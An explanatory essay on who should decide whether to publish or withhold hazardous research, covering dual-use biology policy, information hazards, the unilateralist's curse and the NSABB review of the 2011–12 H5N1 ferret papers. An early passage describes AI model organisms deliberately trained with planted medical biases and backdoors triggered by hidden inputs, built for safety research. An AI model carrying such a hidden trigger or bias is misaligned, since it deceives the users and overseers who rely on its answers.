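# Independent Review of Decisions to Withhold Dangerous Research: From the H5N1 Papers to AI Models and Datasets

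## What is a hazardous research artifact, and what can be decided about it?

Some research produces things that could do serious harm if they were available to everyone. A laboratory may work out how to make a virus more dangerous, or a company may train an AI model that is good at breaking into computers. Someone must then decide whether to publish the result, share it with a few people, hold it back for a time or keep it secret permanently. Biologists have argued publicly over such decisions since at least 2001, and AI researchers since about 2019. People in both fields still disagree about whether the decision should belong to those who did the work or to someone independent of them.

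An *artifact* is anything a research project produces that its makers can pass on, such as a paper, a protocol, a genetic sequence, a dataset, a piece of code, or a trained model. The broad term is useful because one project usually produces several artifacts, and a team can treat them differently, for example by publishing its paper but withholding its data.

An early case in biology came from pest control research. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to limit mouse populations published their finding that a genetically altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone could make the same change to smallpox and defeat the human vaccine. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount the dispute in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The Australian government favoured publishing, largely because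 it thought another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Critics answered that knowing how to alter a virus that kills 30% of the people it infects could only be a threat. Other scientists at the researchers' institution thought the result was predictable and the experiment was a mistake from the start. Some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

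One kind of hazardous artifact in AI research is the *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The name comes from biology. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to take demographic shortcuts on medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman, favouring aggressive treatment because the patient was young, or choosing a low dose because the patient was Asian. They wanted to test whether tools for inspecting a model's inner workings could expose a planted bias. They then released the code, data and trained models publicly. That seems reasonable, since a model that gives biased answers to exam questions would be little use for causing harm. But researchers have also built model organisms with backdoors, meaning bad behaviour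 that a hidden trigger sets off, and it is harder to decide whether to release those.

Both cases are *dual use*. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual-use research as work done for legitimate purposes whose products could be used for good or harm. Because that covers a great deal of science, the policy also defined a smaller class, *dual-use research of concern* (DURC). This was work that specialists could reasonably expect to yield something that could be misused with little or no modification, where the misuse would pose a significant threat to, for example, public health, agriculture or national security. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The definition covered only the life sciences, so even a dangerous language model fell outside it.

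The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, replaced those rules. It centres on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, though DURC remains the familiar term in the literature. The new policy also replaces the old lists of named organisms with a judgement of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that hazardous work could easily fall outside such lists. The change addresses that complaint, but it leaves more to the discretion of whoever assesses the risk.

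The other term that both fields use is *information hazard*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that either causes harm itself or helps someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms. A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* can arise from the news that something is possible, even without specifics, because that may be all a capable developer was missing. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a dangerous fact that was already public and so saves an adversary from having to search for it.

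How hazardous a fact is also depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easy discoveries already, so sharing those mostly helps defenders. But when many unskilled people are the likely misusers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery without help.

### From full publication to not doing the work

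The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US federal committee whose advice does not bind the government, is best known for reviewing two H5N1 bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. Its general guidance from 2007, *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, divides the decision into three parts: what to communicate, when, and to whom. It describes the decision as "not necessarily a binary" one between publishing and secrecy. Openness remained the default, with any restriction "the rare exception rather than the rule". Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) divides AI release decisions the same way, into content, timing and distribution.

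*Redaction* changes the content of a publication by leaving out its most dangerous details. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. With the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This also withheld the sequence from most of the people who could have developed an antitoxin. When other laboratories later obtained the organism, Lewis and colleagues report, their tests contradicted the original findings about how new the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. The redaction had therefore slowed the discovery that the danger was at least partly a mistake.

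In AI, the redacted material is often part of a dataset. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of tools that detect risky requests to language models, released numerical scores but withheld the text of requests that contained sensitive or dual-use instructions. It acknowledges that this limits how fully others can reconstruct the work. A trained model has no passages to delete, so the nearest equivalent is to keep dangerous text out of its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than safeguards added after training did. Redaction of any sort addresses data hazards but does little about idea hazards, because readers of even a heavily redacted paper still learn that the approach worked.

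Authors can also *delay* publication. NSABB wanted any delay to last until a clearly defined endpoint that the parties had agreed on, such as a change in conditions that lowers the risk. Computer security specialists routinely keep a flaw confidential until a fix exists, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a similar delay in biology. The company's researchers found a weakness in the screening that DNA synthesis firms apply to orders, and disclosed it only after the firms had widely adopted fixes. In a *staged release*, the developer releases the work in steps, observing the effects of each before taking the next. In the best-known early attempt at such restraint in AI, OpenAI declined in February 2019 to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 immediately. Some researchers welcomed the caution, but others, as Whittlestone and Ovadya record, thought it futile or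 a bid for publicity.

Distribution is the third thing to vary. Under *controlled access*, only people who have passed a check and agreed to conditions get the artifact. Microsoft gave the sensitive data and code from its screening project to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. An expert committee rules on each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement. The arrangement allows the material to be declassified if the risk subsides. An AI developer can also keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it questions.

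The last option is *not to do the work*, or to do it differently. NSABB's guidance tells researchers to consider modifying or stopping an experiment when its risks outweigh its benefits, and since July 2026 US agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. Lewis and colleagues also prefer early decisions, because a public dispute over a finished result draws attention to what one side wants hidden. Early decisions are harder in AI. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that much AI research develops general capabilities with many uses, so there may be little to object to at the proposal stage.

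These choices differ a good deal in what the decision-maker can take back.

| Choice | What remains open to change | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing | Every copy in circulation |
| Redaction | The authors can add the details later | The published part, including the news that the work succeeded |
| Delay | The authors can publish at any time | The time that defenders lost |
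| Staged release | The steps still to come | The steps already taken |
| Controlled access | The holder can refuse new users or switch off a hosted model | Copies that users already have |
| Not doing the work | Someone can do it later | The time lost |

Publishing a model's parameters, known as releasing *open weights*, belongs in the top row. Anyone can then run or alter the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such models as spreading across borders, allowing misuse that nobody can monitor, and being hard for any single developer to control. Similarly, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warned in 2018 that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a dangerous technical detail in biology.

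This asymmetry is an argument for starting with restriction and loosening it later, but a weaker one than it seems, because secrecy can also do irreversible harm. It might delay countermeasures by a year, and in the meantime someone else may make the same discovery and publish it. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Whittlestone and Ovadya add a political objection, that restricted release can leave control of AI advances with a few wealthy research groups and nations.

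### Who can decide

None of this settles who chooses, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) acknowledges that its proposed ladder of disclosure levels leaves that question open. There are six candidates to make that choice.

The *author* knows the work best and often decides alone. *The Entanglement Wall* sets its own limits on the sensitive text and does not claim formal ethics-board review. The *employer* may be a company or a university. By 2019, Google had said that it reviews its research for potential abuse before sharing it. US research institutions must set up an *institutional review entity* (IRE), a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise, if their federally funded biology could turn into dangerous gain-of-function work.

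The *funder* can use its control of money to act before the artifact exists. Under the US Government's 2026 policy, an agency can revoke a grant and bar a violator from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The *publisher* acts near the end, when much of the information may already be out. NSABB's guidance lists earlier points of disclosure, including grant applications, departmental seminars, conference posters and conversations with collaborators. The 2026 policy places few demands on journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review than usual.

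The *state* can classify information or control its export. Lewis and colleagues note that critics have called both tools inappropriate for biology. Both also conflict with a long tradition of not restricting basic science. A 1985 US directive said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research.

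A *separate board* is a group outside this chain that exists to give a judgement. It usually has no power to act on its conclusions and depends on one of the other five to do so.

Several of these often assess the same project in turn. In the US system for biology, the researcher first attests in writing whether a proposal could involve dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, the researcher and the IRE analyse the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, it sends a fuller assessment to a national board, considers the board's recommendation and decides. Journals may review the work again years later. The process depends heavily on the researcher's attestation, because a researcher who wrongly attests that there is no danger may keep the proposal from ever reaching the board.

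### What "independent" means

Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that a well-established process for release decisions would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. An independent reviewer is therefore a check on needless secrecy as well as on reckless publication. But people use the word "independent" loosely, and a body can be independent in one respect and not in another. It helps to ask five questions that an outsider can check:

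1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the agenda? A body that may only consider what others send it will miss whatever they fail to send.
4. Do the members have a stake in the result, through money, career or research of their own?
5. Does the advice bind anyone?

The fifth question is strictly about power. It belongs here because non-binding advice leaves the decision with whoever received it, who may be the party whose judgement was in doubt.

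The national board in the US chain is called the *independent third-party review body* (ITPRB), and the 2026 policy ordered agencies to establish it within 90 days. The agencies that fund the research set up the board, and its members include officials, so the way it is appointed leaves it fairly close to the people it advises. The policy mentions no separate budget for it. The ITPRB has more independence over its agenda. It writes its own charter and criteria, and besides reviewing the proposals that agencies send, it may randomly audit up to 25% of each year's attestations that a project involves no such research. The board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not define a conflict. It makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

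Microsoft paid for the programme under which an IBBIS committee guards its data, which seems to count against the committee on the second question. But it paid through an endowment meant to last in perpetuity, so it has much less influence over the committee than a donor who renews the budget every year.

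## Why not let the people who made it decide?

The argument for giving someone other than the makers a say over dangerous work has four premises. Makers gain from publishing. Other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Makers may know little about how anyone would misuse their work. And several teams may have the same result, so one team's restraint achieves little if another publishes. Some of these premises may not apply to a given project, and not all of them call for a review board.

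### Gains for the maker, risks for everyone else

Scientific careers depend on publication. Universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists chose not to publish, as Lewis and colleagues observe, and funders increasingly want the data made public too. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, treats this as a conflict of interest between promoting research and preventing its misuse. The conflict need not involve dishonesty, since people tend to give too much weight to benefits that are close and personally meaningful, such as a scientist's enjoyment of the work, and too little to later effects on strangers. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, concludes that leaving the decision to scientists, or to any other single group, would probably skew it.

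Evidence of this in a particular case is hard to find. *Science versus Spin* (Sandman 2012) collects the public statements of Ron Fouchier, the senior author of one of the two H5N1 papers. In autumn 2011 journalists quoted Fouchier as saying that his laboratory's virus passed between ferrets as efficiently as seasonal flu and was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By the end of February 2012, with publication in doubt, he was saying that it spread poorly and had killed none of the ferrets that caught it through the air. Sandman infers that Fouchier first wanted to arouse interest and later to calm people down. Fouchier said that he had been misquoted and that the original manuscript had been clear about the ferrets.

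Sandman criticized the other scientists in the dispute almost as harshly. Experts' views on unrelated technical questions, such as whether ferrets are a good stand-in for humans, nearly always matched their position on publication. So people outside a project can be partisan too. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US board, charged that experts with a stake in the outcome had advised the board on these papers.

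Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an *externality*. Standard theory predicts that people take more risk than is good for society when others will bear it. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applies this to dangerous biology. One of its examples is the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, in England, which the paper traces to poorly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

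The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose leaves the decision with scientists. A laboratory would either buy insurance against the harm it might do or pay a charge set by expert risk assessors, and funders would count that cost when comparing proposals. This seems a good answer for moderate accidents but is a poor one for the worst cases, as Farquhar and colleagues partly acknowledge. A pandemic would cost more than any insurer could pay, and they expect that regulators would still have to manage such risks. Insurance also requires someone to trace the harm to its source, which would be difficult if a stranger misused a published dataset years later.

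Most of the *benefit* of publishing also goes to other people. An academic who publishes at least gets credit, and Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, asks whether such gains in reputation are worth the risk that others will turn a result into a weapon. But a company that sells access to its model may earn more by not publishing it, whether or not it is dangerous. When AI companies judge their own models, their interests could push them towards too much secrecy or too little.

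### Knowing the work and knowing the misuse

Some scientists have held that the uses of their work are not their concern. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about it afterwards. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, points out that nobody accepts this view from an arms manufacturer deciding whom to sell to.

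Douglas takes a better version of the view more seriously. Scientists might pursue knowledge and leave an agency with scientific, security and ethical expertise to judge its likely uses, much as a defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves the court system to produce a just verdict. The agency could assess whole kinds of research at once, so that each laboratory wouldn't have to repeat the work. Douglas objects that scientists can rely on such an agency only if it exists and does its job. In 2014, most research ethics committees had no instructions to consider misuse.

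Salloch doubts those committees could do the job anyway. Their members understand experiments, research law and the protection of patients, but not terrorism or biological warfare, and security agencies may be unwilling to share secrets with them. Farquhar and colleagues also note that neither grant applicants nor grant makers tend to include specialists in risk assessment.

This argument supports expertise more than independence, since a maker could hire a specialist. The specialist's advantage may also be modest. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* concedes that it is hard to know how someone will misuse a piece of knowledge without extraordinary insight into that person's plans.

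### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that letting makers decide is a problem when several teams hold the same result, even if none of them has selfish interests or a bias towards optimism. Each team estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and releases the result if it thinks so. The result stays secret only if every team decides against release, so in effect the most optimistic team decides for all of them. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly wrong. This *unilateralist's curse* resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

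Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether publishing was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to introduce wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not.

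A simple model shows how strong the effect is. Let the true value of releasing something be −1, meaning that release would do harm. Each team's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A team wrongly releases if its estimate is positive, which requires an error greater than +1 and happens with probability *p*, about 16%. The chance that all of *N* teams hold back is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For five teams this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, even though each team decides correctly 84% of the time.

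If the five teams instead vote and abide by the majority, a harmful release requires at least three of them to make the same mistake, which has about a 3% chance of happening. The teams know no more than before, but the risk falls because they act on the middle estimate instead of the highest.

The opposite error, blocking beneficial research, matters just as much when designing a review system. Suppose the true value of releasing the work is +1 and each of five reviewers can veto it. If each reviewer wrongly sees the work as harmful 16% of the time, at least one of them blocks it about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse with the sign reversed, and suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples.

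| Who decides | Chance that harmful work (−1) gets out | Chance that good work (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| One team or one reviewer | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |

So outside review can make decisions worse if it only adds people who can say no. European researchers who plan gain-of-function work must justify it to their institution, their funder, ethics committees and national authorities, according to *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?*. If those four bodies judged independently and each could refuse, they would turn away a good proposal of this kind about half the time. The model treats a harmful release and a lost benefit as equally large, but a veto may still be the better rule if the harm could be a pandemic.

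The figures also depend on the teams' errors being independent, which is seldom true in practice because scientists in one field read the same papers and share many assumptions. If all five teams made exactly the same error, they would behave like a single team, and every figure in the table would be 16%. If half the variance in each team's error came from a source they all share, at least one of the five would release the harmful work about 41% of the time, and a majority would approve it about 11% of the time. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also removes much of the advantage of voting.

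A bias that all the teams share is a worse problem. Suppose career rewards lead every team to overrate release by half a standard deviation. A team deciding alone then releases the harmful work 31% of the time, and a majority of five approves it 17% of the time, slightly more often than a single unbiased team would. A vote among makers therefore works well against the unilateralist's curse but does little about a conflict of interest they all share, which takes voters with different interests to correct.

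Teams could also correct for the curse without a board, by asking how valuable release would be if they were the most optimistic of the teams able to do it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious teams should be when true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do. With four teams, each should release only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. In the example of harmful work, that would cut the chance of release from about 50% to about 9%. But each team has to know roughly how many others hold the result and trust them to be equally cautious. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such reasoning, and suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to an existing institution or holding a vote.

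How much the curse matters in practice depends on what happens after the decision. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions often cope. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Armstrong worries more about rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, which have few such safeguards. In Armstrong's account, the flu researchers tended to rely on internal review and on colleagues with very similar priorities, which are methods for managing ordinary research risks. On this view, open-weight models seem a clear case for concern, since nobody can recall them after release.

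### The case against outside review

Outside reviewers start out knowing less than the makers. Farquhar and colleagues, who want specialists to price the risk, still think researchers are best placed to judge a project's intellectual merit and chances of success. Secrecy widens the gap, because an outsider cannot judge a dangerous finding without learning what it is, and telling enough outsiders amounts to releasing it, as *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their paper, points out. A small panel sworn to confidentiality avoids most of this problem, provided that the makers explain the work to it. The makers' knowledge is strongest on what the artifact does, but they may have no special insight into whether a stranger could use it to hurt people.

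Blame is a more serious difficulty. A reviewer who approves work that later helps to kill people may have to answer for it publicly, but if the same reviewer holds up work that would have led to a vaccine, nobody can name the people who died for lack of it. Reviewers who fear blame will refuse too much, and adding more of them does not help if they all share that fear. In the model, if fear of blame lowers every reviewer's estimate by 1, reviewers reject good work with a true value of +1 half the time, even under majority vote.

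The H5N1 dispute suggests that boards can also come under pressure to allow publication. Sandman notes that before the dispute NSABB had never recommended against publishing a paper, and that it then reversed itself "under considerable pressure", while many scientists were angry about censorship. Authors can complain when a board holds up their work, but future patients cannot, so the worry remains wherever the authors have little influence or the benefits are far off. Requiring a board to state in writing what would be lost by a refusal would help somewhat.

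Delay can also hurt defenders. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature among the "bad actors" in the flu case, because withholding the mutations keeps them from the people who watch for them in wild viruses. Openness also lets other scientists find mistakes, as they did with the supposedly new botulinum toxin. But the researchers chose secrecy themselves in that case, so it doesn't support letting makers decide. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote warned against impeding competitors for professional or commercial motives, which tempts a maker more than an independent board. Salloch cites an argument that other scientists can often confirm a result without full access to its dangerous parts.

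Another objection is that review is futile, because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Douglas offers three replies. First, individual restraint sometimes works. In January 2012 Fouchier and other flu researchers agreed to pause certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year although any of them could have broken it. Second, short delays can add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. Third, a scientist may have reason not to join a group that is doing wrong, even if staying out makes no difference, much as people feel obliged to cut their own carbon emissions. The pause is encouraging, but it involved a small community of researchers who knew one another, and it would be harder to repeat among competing companies.

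The broadest objection is that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites dissenters such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have been good for humanity on balance. They reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that science now rewards originality, so the old restraints on it have weakened.

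The hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. A vote among the officials with access would presumably have kept them secret. But a reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that most of those officials had taken part in what the papers revealed. A wider group might well have voted for release, so the case counts against leaving such decisions to people with a stake in them.

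Review can also help the researchers themselves, if it comes early enough. Scientists often hide their plans for fear that a rival will publish first, so they miss out on advice, according to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. Its example is a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. If other experts had known of the plan, they might have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. The paper proposes that experts from several fields, with no conflicts of interest, review such plans confidentially before the experiments begin. Researchers would have to trust the panel with unpublished ideas, which is a reason to keep their rivals off it. But those rivals may be the only other people who fully understand the work.

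## How did the US biosecurity board decide on the H5N1 papers?

By early 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Few people had caught it because the virus spread mainly among birds, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to pass easily between mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out using ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus until it spread from ferret to ferret through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, H1N1.

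The hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Accounts differed on how lethal Fouchier's virus was, and much of the later argument depended on this.

### How the papers reached the board

Before publishing the result, Fouchier announced at a flu conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked and that this was "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had sent a paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*.

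Accounts differ on who asked NSABB, the federal advisory board on biosecurity, for advice on the papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a later review, says the journals' editors did. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, writes that someone showed the manuscripts to the White House's national security staff. The staff took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, and HHS asked the board for advice. Ehrlich's version fits the board's rules better, because the board could review a project only when HHS asked.

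Those rules go back to the board's origins. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, there were calls to limit the publication of research that terrorists could use. Scientists feared censorship and lobbied to regulate themselves with help from an advisory board of scientists, which the government set up in 2004. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, Paul Keim, the board's acting chair during the H5N1 dispute, said that most of its work had been "to push back against harsher regulations", and John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said that it "was set up not to do anything".

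By Keim's count, the government had asked the board to review only six papers since its founding. Two of them, in 2005, described how scientists had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, which is thought to have killed more than 20 million people. The board favoured open publication and asked only that the authors explain the benefits to public health. H5N1 worried the members more because it killed a far higher share of known patients than the 1918 virus had, and because they were unsure how well vaccines and drugs would work or how many people could get them. Kenneth Berns, a microbiologist on the board, found the risk of misuse more frightening than in any earlier case.

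### The advice to redact both papers

The board and a working group of its members spent hundreds of hours on the manuscripts in closed session. On 20 December 2011, the NIH announced their advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also recommended that the authors explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions.

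Twenty-two members explained their unanimous vote in a joint article in January, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be unusually large, because a virus that stayed as lethal and spread among people might cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918, and concluded that it outweighed the benefits of full publication. But they wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that governments could prepare, which meant accepting what Bostrom calls an idea hazard while trying to contain the data hazard.

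The board treated both papers the same way, although it knew that the viruses differed. The January article says that only one of the altered viruses was still highly pathogenic, meaning able to cause severe disease. *Nature* published an interview with Keim at the same time. The press notice for the interview, Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*, said he would explain why the board had advised redacting Kawaoka's paper even though that virus was not highly pathogenic.

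The board had no legal authority over either journal, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. HHS accepted the board's advice and asked the journals to follow it. The editors agreed to consider redaction only if the government found a way to get the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. That condition decided the outcome, because the government never found a way to do this.

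### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) had its own reason to worry, which concerned the sharing of flu samples. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had agreed on a framework for countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate to share samples, and for those who receive the samples to share the benefits. If the US government withheld findings that came from such samples, the countries that had supplied them might reasonably question whether to send more.

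The WHO convened 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, during flu researchers' voluntary pause on such experiments. The group read both the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) lists Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of the US institute that had funded them, and a member of NSABB among the participants. Countries where H5N1 was circulating also sent representatives. Most of the 22 were flu researchers, according to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

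The group preferred full publication on public-health grounds, after a delay in which the WHO would explain the work to the public and experts would review its safety. It rejected redaction for these two papers because nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the missing details, and the methods were so widely used that a knowledgeable scientist could probably work those details out.

That second reason is a good argument against redaction, but it also weakens part of the case for publishing. If any competent flu scientist could fill the gaps, withholding the details would have hardly hindered them. It would have hindered less skilled people, the group Lewis and colleagues think secrecy is most useful against.

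The organizers had also asked participants for practical solutions on access to the findings and storage of the viruses, and told them not to debate the wider social questions. They left the overall risks and benefits of the research for later meetings. Fouchier said he was "pleasantly surprised" by how much the group agreed on. But David Fidler, an expert on international security law, told Butler that the deadlock remained, because Keim and the US government's representatives still opposed full publication.

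### The second vote

HHS then reconvened NSABB, which met in private on 29 and 30 March. The members read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors, and received a classified briefing. They also heard from flu researchers, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 that the journal should publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper, "but not as currently written".

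The majority attached two conditions to Fouchier's paper. He had to make several scientific clarifications, and he could not add any information that would help someone build a highly pathogenic virus able to spread between mammals through the air. Press reports often left out these conditions and described the decision as a vote for full publication. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) gave the count as 18 to 6, but only 18 members voted.

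In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's later, and the Dutch government, which had invoked European export-control law, was still conducting its own review in April.

### The board's test

NSABB said in March that it supported unrestricted communication of research, with two exceptions. One was for information that someone could "directly" misuse to create a "significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety. The other was for risks so great that "no amount of potential benefits" could justify them.

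The members applied this with a checklist adapted from their 2007 guidance. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) reproduces the checklist, which begins with questions about risk. Could someone use the information to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment, and how soon? Does it reveal a weakness in a country's defences? Might the public misunderstand it?

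Before considering benefits, the members must ask whether the paper is one of the very rare cases in which no benefit could outweigh the risk. It is such a case only if misuse would do severe harm to large populations in the near future and would need little skill, only readily available materials and almost no further information. There must also be no adequate countermeasure. Under the checklist, such a paper should not be communicated. Otherwise the members list the benefits, weigh them against the risks and decide on the content, timing and distribution of the publication.

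The checklist has no scores or weights. NSABB itself concluded from the 12-to-6 split that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

The wording of the test also seems to have become more demanding between the two votes. In January the members said they advised redaction because harm outweighed benefit. In March they started from a presumption of openness, and the majority asked whether the danger was direct and near. A paper could do more harm than good in the long run without posing a direct, near-term threat. NSABB says it relied on the same tools throughout, so the change may be one of emphasis. Still, the majority recommended publishing both papers in March while agreeing that they continued to raise dual-use concerns.

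### Were the data "immediately enabling"?

The majority found that the data were "not immediately enabling", meaning that the revised papers did not appear to let anyone endanger the public in the near term. Its main reason was that the changes the papers described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets.

The six dissenters held that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They believed that his virus spread through the air, as he said, and that it appeared to be as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain he had started from, which was known to be highly pathogenic in humans. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

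Both sides were interpreting the same clarification from one of the authors, who had told the board that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. According to NSABB's draft report, natural H5N1 also killed ferrets only when researchers gave it to them directly, yet it had killed more than half of its known human patients. The ferret result is therefore weak evidence that Fouchier's virus would be mild in people. It is not strong evidence that the virus would be deadly either, since a virus can lose some of its virulence as it adapts to a new host.

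Neither team had collected the data that might have settled the matter. The WHO's report on the Geneva meeting, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, describes both studies as proofs of principle that were not designed to measure how pathogenic the viruses were or how well they spread. The members were therefore voting on a question that the experiments could not answer. In that situation, a lot depends on which side has to prove its case, and the board's presumption of openness put the burden on those who wanted to restrict publication.

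The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials look for dangerous strains in birds, pigs and people, judge the threat from circulating viruses and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority doubted that wild viruses would evolve the way the laboratory ones had. They worried that officials who concentrated on these mutations might overlook more important ones. They also pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread, so even useful data would probably not bring their full benefit soon.

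On this point, the minority seems to have had the better argument about the near term, though the majority may still have been right over a longer period. The timescales matter because the majority applied a strict near-term test to the risks, but the benefits it counted included improvements that it said needed more research to confirm.

The majority also argued that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information, and that other governments might see the United States as withholding findings that could protect their people. The minority had no direct answer to this. They agreed that cooperation was essential but did not think it outweighed the danger in this case.

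### Why did the members change their minds?

About a dozen board members who had favoured redacting Fouchier's paper in the autumn voted to publish it in March, and the whole board changed its position on Kawaoka's. CIDRAP News quoted the board's explanation on the day, that "the additional information changed the board's risk-benefit calculation".

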